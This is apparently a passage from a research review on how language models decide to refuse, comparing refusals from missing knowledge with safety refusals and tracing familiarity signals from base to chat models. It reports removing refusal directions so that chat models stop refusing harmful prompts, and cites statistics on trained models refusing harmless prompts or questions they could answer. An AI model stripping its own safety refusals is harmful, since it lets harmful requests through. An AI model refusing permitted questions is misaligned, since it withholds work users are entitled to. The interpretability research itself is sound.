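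A probe can transfer poorly despite the high cosine because it can rely on whichever cue best separates its own training examples, rather than on the average direction. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for refusal in general and one for a target that doesn't exist. Controls are at $(0, 0)$, safety refusals at $(1, 0)$ and knowledge refusals at $(1, 0.9)$, so the two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.74.

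A safety probe that uses only the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5, classifies knowledge refusals correctly. A knowledge probe might give the second coordinate twice the weight of the first because the second is more reliable. Knowledge refusals then score 2.8 and controls score 0, so the threshold is 1.4, halfway between them. Safety refusals score only 1, so the probe misclassifies all of them as controls.

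In this example, the knowledge probe still scores every safety refusal above every control, so only its threshold is wrong. A misplaced threshold could also partly explain the low transfer accuracy in the study, and reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help to test this. The asymmetry itself is robust, though, since it held for all six models, the two newer models and a separate set of 125 matched examples, and when the researchers reversed the order of the extra training.

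### Commit, then specify

The study summarises its findings as "commit, then specify". The model first commits to refusing, using a component that both kinds of refusal share. Later layers then specify the grounds, which are either missing knowledge or a rule against helping. (Nguyen and colleagues use "commit" in the opposite sense, for a model that commits to answering.)

The evidence for the later stage comes from the parts of the two directions that don't overlap. The researchers took the part specific to knowledge refusal at the final layer. Then, at each earlier layer, they measured how strongly the average shift for each kind of refusal points along it. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network and separated only in the final layers.

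The separation at the last layer follows from the definition, since the parts left after removing the shared midpoint always point in opposite directions. The informative result is how late the separation starts, though this may be somewhat exaggerated because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow in later layers and the researchers didn't scale the shifts to a common length. When they repeated the measurement with reference directions from other layers, the separation was still concentrated late.

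The researchers also identified which tokens each final-layer direction promotes. The shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "legal" and "privacy". When the researchers added each direction's specific part separately in a matched example, the wording of the refusal shifted towards missing knowledge or towards safety, depending on which part they added.

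This supports the idea that late layers determine how a refusal is worded, but it doesn't mean that the reason for refusing comes into play only after the model has moved towards refusal. A knowledge prompt differs from its control mainly in whether the target exists, so the model must already have responded to that difference when it moved towards refusal. The asymmetry between the probes was also present from the early layers. It is therefore plausible that, for an unfamiliar name, a familiarity signal feeds into a general tendency to refuse, which later layers turn into a statement about missing information.

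If the two kinds of refusal share a component, training one should affect the other. The researchers' training runs provide a behavioural test of this. They measured refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before and after training for knowledge refusal alone. They also measured refusals on ordinary trivia questions before and after training for safety refusal alone.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before and after knowledge training | Trivia questions refused, before and after safety training |
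|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4% → 59.6% | 17.2% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% → 54.8% | 24.5% → 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8% → 68.6% | 12.2% → 41.9% |

Five of the six rates rose. The exception is Gemma's rate on harmless prompts, most of which the original model already refused. The extra trivia refusals weren't all improvements, because the share of correct answers also fell in every model, from 63.1% to 48.5% for Llama.

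The order of training also mattered. Llama refused 15.2% of the harmless prompts when knowledge training came before safety training, but 74.8% when the order was reversed. A developer who teaches a model to say "I don't know" therefore has to recheck its safety refusals, even if none of the new training examples involve safety.

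## Did fine-tuning reuse the base model's signal or learn a new one?

Ferrando and colleagues found that directions from the base model also affect the chat model, and they take this as a sign that chat fine-tuning "repurposed" an existing mechanism. But they ran their refusal experiments only on finished chat models, and several training histories could produce a chat model that refuses when someone adds the unknown-entity direction. Distinguishing between these histories requires comparing the chat model with its base model.

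### Four explanations

Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse a question about a name is

$$R = g\,(x \cdot d),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector at the name, $d$ is the direction along which the model detects unfamiliar names, and $g$ is how strongly the detector promotes refusal. The base model has its own values, $d_{\text{base}}$ and $g_{\text{base}}$, and so does the chat model. The explanations differ in what fine-tuning did to them.

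| Explanation | Detector | Link to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | unchanged, $d_{\text{chat}} = d_{\text{base}}$ | absent in the base model ($g_{\text{base}} = 0$), added by fine-tuning |
| Strengthening | unchanged | weak in the base model, stronger in the chat model |
| New detector | $d_{\text{chat}}$ overlaps $d_{\text{base}}$ but isn't the same | runs from the new detector |
| Generic refusal | irrelevant | strong pushes cause refusal whatever the direction represents |

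If fine-tuning only added a link from the signal to refusal, the base model shouldn't decline questions about Wilson Brown more often than ones about LeBron James, even when the prompt is laid out as a conversation with an assistant. If fine-tuning strengthened an existing link, the base model should decline more often for Brown, and adding the unknown direction should widen the difference.

If fine-tuning learned a new detector, a direction fitted to the chat model should change that model's refusals more, at natural strengths, than a direction fitted to the base model by the same method. If the steering results reflect only generic refusal, equally strong pushes along other meaningful directions should cause about as many refusals, and removing the unknown-entity direction from an unsteered model should have no effect.

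For portability, reuse and strengthening come to much the same thing, because the chat model inherits its detector in both cases.

### What the steering controls can rule out

The random latents in the original experiment test a crude version of generic refusal, in which any disturbance of the right size makes the model refuse. But a random latent may represent something with no obvious connection to refusing, such as French grammar or sports scores. Latents for error messages, trick questions or private information would be a harder test.

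Comparing $d_{\text{base}}$ with random latents also can't show whether the chat model reuses the old detector or has learned a new one that overlaps it. A large push along $d_{\text{base}}$ also pushes along any direction it overlaps, so it could trigger a new detector. A random latent would have almost no overlap with either detector, so it would fail to cause refusals in either case.

Orthogonalisation is more informative here, because removing $d_{\text{base}}$ barely weakens a signal along a direction that overlaps it only slightly. Halving the signal would require a cosine of about 0.71 between the two directions. Orthogonalisation sharply reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B, so a new detector that barely overlaps the old one poorly explains the result in that model. The result is also evidence against generic refusal, but weaker evidence, because the experiment had no random-latent control.

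The evidence could also fit a new detector that takes the old signal as an input, because removing the old signal would disable the new detector. In that case, fine-tuning would have added a stage to the old detector without replacing it, which is close to reuse.

Neither control tests whether the base model already had a link to refusal, since that prediction is about the base model. Che and Li's experiments at natural strengths don't settle the question either. In Gemma, the unknown latent from the base model accounted for little of the natural gap in abstention, while a difference of averages fitted to the chat model accounted for more. We would expect this result if fine-tuning had created a new detector, but the two directions also came from different methods. Fitting a difference of averages to the base model and copying its natural values into the chat model would remove this confound.

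### Stored facts stay where they were

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. For each base model, they examined the developer's chat model and another model post-trained with supervised fine-tuning only.

They began with where the models store facts. One pair of statements is "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. The researchers used activation patching to copy vectors from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded

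$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}.$$

Averaging $M$ over many pairs shows which layers and tokens matter. In both base and chat models, the important tokens were mostly the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token.

Across seven datasets, the maps for the Llama base model and its chat version correlated at 0.98 to nearly 1.00. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because the researchers first set everything in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and two maps that agree at many irrelevant positions will correlate highly. Single positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, fine-tuning clearly didn't move the facts to a different part of the network.

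Du and colleagues also copied vectors between models. Vectors from the base model almost always shifted the post-trained model's answer as its own vectors would, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones.

Reuse requires that a chat model's later layers can still use what the base model's earlier layers produce, and this result supports that for facts. But the failures in the other direction indicate that the chat model's vectors contain something the base model can't use, so fine-tuning did more than add a refusal to an otherwise unchanged network.

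### Truth directions carry over better than refusal directions

Du and colleagues next computed a truthfulness direction, the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. To test it, they added the direction while the model judged false statements. If $P$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ before this change and $\tilde{P}$ is the average after it, the effect is

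$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P},$$

which is 1 if the model switches completely to "TRUE". They also subtracted the direction for true statements and scored that in a similar way.

In the Llama chat model, the base model's truth direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 across six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the chat model's own truth direction. The two effects never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave the truth direction almost unchanged.

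The results for refusal were very different. The researchers computed a direction in both the base model and the chat model by subtracting the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They added each direction to the chat model on harmless prompts to cause refusals, and removed it on harmful prompts to prevent them. The table shows how often the chat models refused.

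| Chat model | Test | Unmodified | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | added, harmless prompts | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | removed, harmful prompts | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | added, harmless prompts | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | removed, harmful prompts | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | added, harmless prompts | 3% | 68% | 27% |
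| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | removed, harmful prompts | 85% | 4% | 13% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions carry over poorly from base to chat models. This holds for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction worked nearly as well as removing the chat model's own. The Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning is another exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model itself.

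Factors other than a change in the refusal mechanism could also explain the failures. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so its direction mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless topics. The chat model refused 98% of them, so its direction also includes the decision to refuse. The two Llama directions also came from different token positions, but this can't explain the failure in Gemma, where the layer and position were the same.

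A further result suggests that the base model contributes more than the table implies. The direction from the Llama model with supervised fine-tuning also strongly affected refusal in Meta's chat model. Adding it made the chat model refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones from 98% to 36%. The two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, so they are unlikely to have learned such similar directions independently. More likely, the base model already contained much of what both use, and comparing harmful with harmless prompts in the base model failed to isolate it.

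The study covers only refusals of harmful requests, so it is evidence about refusals from lack of knowledge only by analogy. Familiarity seems more like truth than like refusal, because the model infers it from the input, whereas refusal is a response. If the analogy holds, fine-tuning should preserve the familiarity direction and change the response attached to it, consistent with the reuse hypothesis. But the model may not handle a fact about Paris and a lack of facts about Wilson Brown in the same way, and the study included no unfamiliar names.

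### Base models that already refuse

The strengthening explanation requires a base model that already declines some requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models decline some harmful requests. They gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using prompts formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

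The researchers computed refusal directions in the chat models and applied them to the base models. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding the direction increased refusals and removing it stopped nearly all of them. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning reinforced a refusal mechanism that these two base models already had.

This result and Du and colleagues' finding that the base direction did little in the chat version of the same Gemma model can both be true, as a toy example with two coordinates shows. Harmless prompts are at $(0,0)$ in both models. Harmful prompts are at $(1,0)$ in the base model, which refuses when the first coordinate is at least 1. Fine-tuning adds a second, larger component, so harmful prompts are at $(1,2)$ in the chat model, which refuses when the coordinates add up to at least 2.

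| Intervention | Result | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chat direction added to a harmless prompt in the base model | $(1,2)$ | refusal |
| Chat direction removed from a harmful prompt in the base model | $(0.8,-0.4)$ | answer |
| Base direction added to a harmless prompt in the chat model | $(1,0)$ | answer |
| Base direction removed from a harmful prompt in the chat model | $(0,2)$ | refusal |

Fine-tuning can preserve the base model's signal and still make a direction fitted to the base model nearly useless in the chat model. That direction fails because it lacks the component that fine-tuning added. The direction fitted to the chat model still works in the base model because it includes the original component.

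Recent base models may also have learned to refuse from chat assistants' replies. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were released after ChatGPT, and their pretraining text may contain its replies. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that Qwen2's developers included synthetic text and instruction data in pretraining, which makes the distinction between base and chat models less clear. If conversations of this kind taught a base model to refuse, some behavior that seems to come from ordinary pretraining is actually the result of early chat training.

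LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful instructions, but the refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. Removing a refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed the mechanism more in this model, though they say LLaMA 1 may just be less capable.

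Steering LLaMA 1 with its own direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. These are the closest thing in the study to knowledge refusals. One commenter's best guess at the reason was that phrases such as "I don't know how to" are very common online. If so, a base model imitating an assistant already has words for admitting ignorance before any fine-tuning.

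The prompt strongly affects how often the model uses them. Another commenter found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt, but 100% when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant. A base model's refusal rate therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model.

For fine-tuning to have strengthened an existing link, the base model must already decline more often because a name is unfamiliar. This study tested base models on harmful and harmless instructions, not on known and unknown entities. Researchers could ask the base version of Gemma 2 2B the same questions about known and unknown players and films, in a conversational format, and compare how often it declines for each group. Repeating the test with the unknown direction added would show whether the link runs through that direction. If the base model declined equally often for both groups and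 adding the direction made no difference, that would favour reuse over strengthening.

### Old features with new triggers

Fine-tuning could also keep a direction but change what activates it, as in Galichin and colleagues' account of feature drift. Their case study again concerns harmful requests, in Gemma 2 2B. Using an SAE trained on the base model, they identified the 64 latents whose activation rose most from harmless to harmful prompts in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets.

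They then approximated the chat model's refusal direction as a weighted sum of each set of 64 latents and tested both approximations in the chat model.

| | 64 latents chosen in the chat model | 64 latents chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts after removal (originally 100%) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

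All 128 choices come from a dictionary that the base model already had, so the latents that matter for refusal existed before fine-tuning. But harmful prompts didn't activate them much in the base model. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make existing directions respond to new inputs.

The approximation's cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction is far better than chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically reach only about 0.17 at best. But the approximation captures only about a quarter of that direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). The rest may lie along other old latents or along directions that the dictionary lacks, so fine-tuning could still have added something else.

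Fine-tuning might also have kept the unknown latent's direction but changed which inputs activate it, which would be neither simple reuse nor a new detector. For example, the latent might also become active on questions about tomorrow's weather, or stop responding to obscure songs. Steering and orthogonalisation would not reveal this drift, because they intervene on the direction regardless of what normally activates it. Detecting it would require comparing the latent's activation on the same names in the base and chat models.

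Che and Li's detection scores come from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Both latents still detected familiarity after fine-tuning, though the unknown-entity latent did so only fairly well. Scores for the same names in the base model would show whether fine-tuning made that latent worse at this.

### Latents that appear only in the chat model

The best candidates for newly learned detectors come from crosscoders trained on a base model and its chat version together. Each latent $j$ has two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, but only one activation, which both models share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify latents by the relative lengths of these directions:

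$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

A value of 1 means the base direction has zero length, so the latent appears only in the chat model. A value of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long.

Standard crosscoder training greatly overstates the number of chat-only latents. It penalizes the length of each direction, so if a concept is present but weak in the base model, training may shrink its base direction to zero to reduce the penalty. The base model may also represent the concept through a combination of other latents. To check for both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much each supposedly chat-only latent helped to reconstruct the base model's vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, 2,132 of 3,176 of these latents (67%) were substantially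 present in the base model.

They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents and does not penalize vector length. It had 62,373 shared latents and 134 chat-only ones, of which only one failed the check. Fine-tuning seems to have added few concepts at the middle layer of this model.

A latent counts as shared if its base and chat directions have similar lengths, even if they point different ways, so the count of shared latents can overstate reuse. Only 61% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between the two directions. A familiarity latent could therefore count as shared even if its direction changed enough to make a direction taken from the base model less effective in the chat model.

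Some of the chat-only latents concern the limits of what the model can answer. One is active when the user states something false, and another when a request leaves out necessary information. The most relevant one, which the researchers label "knowledge boundaries", is strongly active on the question "What is the current Gold price?" but inactive on "What determines the current Gold price?". It also responds to a question about how the Giants played yesterday, but not to one about who the Giants are.

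If this latent drives knowledge refusals, fine-tuning may have built at least part of the mechanism. But the four examples contrast current information with general knowledge and contain no unfamiliar names, so the latent may only detect questions that need live data. It could still matter for unknown entities, since one of Gemma's stock replies about them is that it has no access to real-time information. Measuring the latent's activation on questions about Wilson Brown and LeBron James would show whether it responds to unfamiliarity.

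A "chat-only" latent isn't necessarily new, either. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a latent that fine-tuning created from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. This is because the two models share each latent's activation. Suppose that the base model uses a direction only for unfamiliar names, and that the chat model also uses it for questions about the gold price. The crosscoder must have a latent that is active on the gold question. That latent's chat direction would be the old one, but its base direction would be zero because the base model doesn't use the direction there, so the results would show the old direction as a new latent.

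This removes most of the apparent conflict with Galichin and colleagues. One could test for drift by comparing the "knowledge boundaries" latent's direction in the chat model with the base model's unfamiliarity directions at the same layer. A high cosine similarity would suggest that fine-tuning kept an existing direction but changed what activates it, while a similarity near zero would suggest a separate signal.

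Inherited and new latents could also work together at different points in the prompt. About 40% of the chat-only latents are mainly active on the template markers, whereas the familiarity latents are active on the name. An inherited detector may therefore respond to the name, and chat-specific latents may then turn its output into a decision before the reply begins. Che and Li found that most of the steering effect seems to depend on tokens after the name, which fits this division but doesn't show that the two kinds of latents are connected.

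### Following the connection through training

Comparing finished models can't show the order in which changes happened. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, comes closer to showing this by measuring a model repeatedly during fine-tuning. The study trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks, including refusing harmful requests. For the three larger tasks, it compared the current activations with the original ones after every 400 training examples. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't test the step from base to chat.

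After 2,000 examples of refusal training, the raw vectors at layer 22 seemed to have hardly changed, with an average cosine of 0.980 to the original vectors. The corresponding cosine for SAE latents fell to 0.707, which suggests that the set of active features changed a good deal. Both results are possible because two vectors with a cosine of 0.98 can still differ by a perpendicular component about 20% as long as the vector, which is large enough to change individual latents. High similarity between base and chat activations is therefore weak evidence that a particular familiarity latent survived.

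Chopra also reports that safety training changes early layers more than late ones, which could mean that fine-tuning alters detection as well as the response. There is too little evidence to establish this difference between layers. The reported counts are 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method picks out unusual directions of change and lists ten features for each, so the comparison is between three directions and one.

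The experiment that would best separate the explanations is to follow the connection from familiarity to refusal while a base model becomes a chat model. None of these comparison studies does this, and Galichin and colleagues list the training dynamics behind drift as a question for future work. Researchers would fix a set of known and unknown names, find the direction $d_{\text{base}}$, and save checkpoints throughout post-training. At each checkpoint $t$, they would fit a new direction $d_t$ by the same method and measure two quantities. One is the overlap $c_t = d_{\text{base}} \cdot d_t$. The other is the strength of the connection,

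$$g_t = \frac{m_t(x + \delta\, d_{\text{base}}) - m_t(x)}{\delta},$$

where $m_t$ is the log-odds that the model admits ignorance instead of answering, and $\delta$ is the natural difference between unknown and known names along $d_{\text{base}}$. Log-odds are better than refusal rates here because they can reveal a weak link in a base model that never actually declines.

| Explanation | Overlap $c_t$ | Connection $g_t$ |
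|---|---|---|
| Reuse | stays near 1 | starts near 0 and rises as the model learns to abstain |
| Strengthening | stays near 1 | is positive from the start and rises |
| New detector | falls | stays low, while the connection from $d_t$ rises |
| Generic refusal | no particular prediction | is no larger than for other meaningful directions |

The researchers should use the same conversational prompt for every checkpoint, including the base model, so that a change in format doesn't look like a change in the connection. They would also have to record how active the old latents are on each name, or they could mistake drift for reuse.

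A second training run, without examples of admitting ignorance, would make the result more useful. If $g_t$ also rose in that run, learning to act as an assistant would be enough to connect unfamiliar names with abstention. If it rose only in the run with those examples, the connection would come from the refusal training.

Most checkpoints should come early because, in Chopra's refusal training, about four fifths of the total drop in latent similarity at layer 22 had happened by the first measurement, after 400 examples.

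## When a model is trained to abstain, does abstention follow familiarity?

Studying models that have already been fine-tuned gives only indirect evidence about how fine-tuning connects unfamiliar names to refusal. Another approach is to train a model to abstain on chosen examples and see which new questions it then declines. If abstention follows familiarity, the model should decline questions about obscure people but keep answering questions about famous people, even when it has the facts wrong.

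### How developers make abstention data

Developers first test the model on questions whose answers they have. In the training data, they keep the answers to questions the model gets right and change the target replies for the rest to admit ignorance. *R-Tuning* (2023) is an early example. Its main version keeps the correct answer and adds an expression of uncertainty, while another version replaces the answer with a phrase such as "I do not know the answer".

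The labels depend heavily on how one tests the model. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that gives the base model Llama 3.2 3B three worked examples and a question, samples one answer, and repeats this five times with different examples. The question's knowledge score is the share of correct answers. On the general questions of the HaluEval dataset, 48% scored 0 and 12% scored 1. The other 40% scored in between, so a single attempt would label many of them largely by chance.

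Those scores come from a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer would have given 67% of the questions a score of 0, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. About a fifth of the questions would then have taught the model to claim ignorance of something it had answered correctly at least once. The paper also acknowledges that a model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it, a problem that even a perfect judge can't fix.

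The method adds a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer for questions with a score of 0. It also gives more weight in training to questions the model knows better. On HaluEval, the trained model attached the token to 11.4% of its correct answers, compared with 50.2% for a model trained with R-Tuning's two-way labels.

This looks like a big improvement, but the published accuracy and precision figures imply that the new model also flagged fewer of its wrong answers, about 56% instead of 90%. The gap between the two rates grew only from about 39 to 45 points. Graded labels may help a model separate what it knows from what it doesn't, but most of the drop in needless warnings came from giving fewer warnings. (*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a dedicated measure of knowledge-aware refusal, the Refusal Index.)

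### Why such data could connect familiarity to refusal

Abstention data reward the model for giving the same reply to a large group of questions about different people and topics, all of which it failed to answer correctly. If an internal signal already tracks which questions the model fails, connecting that signal to "I don't know" lowers the loss on the whole group at once. Memorising which questions to decline would be slower and wouldn't help with new ones.

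A simplified calculation shows why an existing signal has a head start. Suppose that training adjusts only a vector $w$, which turns the residual stream vector $x$ into the log-odds of abstaining, $w \cdot x$. It starts at zero, and half of the examples call for abstention. With the usual logistic loss, the first training step changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu_{\text{abstain}} - \mu_{\text{answer}}),$$

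where $\eta$ is the step size and each $\mu$ is the average vector for one group. The first step therefore points along the difference of averages, the kind of direction that produced most of the natural gap in abstention when Che and Li tested it in Llama.

That step would also pick up incidental differences between the groups, such as how the developers phrased the questions. Actual fine-tuning changes every layer, so it could still produce a new detector if that lowered the loss further.

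Models can also learn to abstain only when instructed to, regardless of what they know. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt.

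### Unfamiliar questions get the replies that unfamiliar examples had

The early statement of how training labels affect unfamiliar questions comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the difficulty of fitting examples about which the base model knows nothing. The model can still lower its loss on these examples by learning what replies to them usually look like. The best reply that ignores the question is a "blind guess",

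$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target reply or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the mix of replies that the unfamiliar examples have. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix for new unfamiliar questions.

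To test this, they trained copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They measured a question's unfamiliarity by the number of wrong answers in 12 samples from the base model. The copies differed only in their labels:

| Labels in the training data | Replies to new questions as unfamiliarity rises |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | more "I don't know" |
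| As many "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity | no change in how often the model abstains |

The last copy's training data contained as many admissions of ignorance as the second's, so their number alone doesn't explain the second copy's behaviour. A multiple-choice test showed that the effect isn't specific to abstention. When the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

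Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

from answering. If abstaining also costs 3 points, answering is never worse. If abstaining costs nothing, it is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.6. Models trained with the first scheme increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and models trained with the second increasingly abstained.

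These experiments support part of the reuse hypothesis. The test questions were new, so the model couldn't have learned from the abstention labels which ones it could answer. That information must have come largely from pretraining. But Kang and colleagues studied only the models' replies, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning used an existing familiarity direction or built a new detector from other information in the base model.

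Their measure of unfamiliarity also applies to the whole question, including the requested fact. They leave open what happens when a question is only partly familiar, such as one asking for an obscure fact about a famous person.

### Two ways to be wrong about a person

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* examines that case. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The paper calls this an associated hallucination, because the wrong answer draws on a strong association between Obama and Chicago in the training text. It would be an unassociated hallucination if the model made up "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person it has no information about.

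The researchers gave the base models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

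where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if the name made no difference. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The cutoff is strict, since some correct answers also fall below the average for correct answers. So some of the unassociated hallucinations probably drew on the name to some extent.

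The kind of error Llama made depended strongly on the person's popularity. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated hallucinations. For the people with the most views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of the errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular group.

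The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives their AUROC for Llama.

| Information used | Unassociated or correct | Associated or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Vector at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The vector at the name behaves much like a familiarity signal. It separates people the model has learned something about from people it has learned nothing about, but it poorly predicts whether an answer about a well-known person is right. Page views do nearly as well on unassociated errors, so this result can't show that the vector represents knowledge rather than popularity.

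The classification also makes associated hallucinations resemble correct answers, because it selects errors that rely heavily on the name. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention measurements. The problem is smaller for the vector at the name, because the model computes that vector before later tokens attend to it.

### Which refusals carry over to new questions

For the refusal experiment, the researchers trained one version of each base model to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and another to refuse prompts that had led to associated ones. The training data for each version contained 1,000 refusals, drawn from ten templates, and 1,000 correct answers. The test used 200 new prompts of each kind.

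| Llama trained to refuse | Refusals on unassociated prompts | Refusals on associated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% |

The version trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 29.5% of the prompts that the original model had answered correctly, almost the same as its 28% refusal rate on associated hallucinations. One would expect this of a model that had learned to abstain based on familiarity, since associated hallucinations are wrong answers about familiar people. The paper reports a similar pattern in Mistral.

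Both models started as base models, so the experiment is a small version of the step from base to chat, with full control over the refusal data. Refusal generalised well where the base model's vectors already separated the two groups, and badly where the groups overlapped. This fits the idea that fine-tuning relies on a signal from pretraining.

However, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, in a single pass through 2,000 examples, which leaves little room to learn a new detector. More training might teach a model to refuse more of the associated errors. They also didn't test whether the new refusals depended on a familiarity direction. Orthogonalising the trained model against the base model's "unknown" direction would test that.

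Training chat models further doesn't seem to change the signal much either. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the probes for knowledge refusal were about equally accurate before and after extra refusal training. But the original chat models already refused all the study's refusal prompts, so the extra training had little to improve.

A model can be familiar with a subject without having learned the fact in question, and abstention training that relies on familiarity will not distinguish between the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku made this kind of error when it invented an attribution to Andrej Karpathy.

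Of every 100 answers Llama gave about the most viewed people, 52 were correct, 14 were associated hallucinations and 34 were unassociated ones. If the refusal rates above held for this group, the trained model would still give about 37 of the correct answers, 10 of the associated hallucinations and 6 of the unassociated ones. Accuracy among the answers it gives would rise from 52% to about 69%, but associated hallucinations, which are the hardest errors to detect from the model's internal state, would rise from 29% to about 62% of its errors.

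### An uncertainty signal before the answer

To catch errors about familiar subjects, a model needs a signal about the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in chat models. They excluded questions the model refused and split the rest by whether it answered correctly.

They also read the residual stream at a different place. Familiarity latents are active at the end of a name, before the model has read the rest of the question. Here the researchers used a template marker between the question and the reply. For each SAE latent, they computed

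$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{correct}} - \bar a_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}/n_{\text{wrong}}}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the latent's average activation, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of questions. This score uses how strongly a latent is active, whereas the separation score for familiarity counts only whether it is active at all. The researchers again chose latents that did well across entity types.

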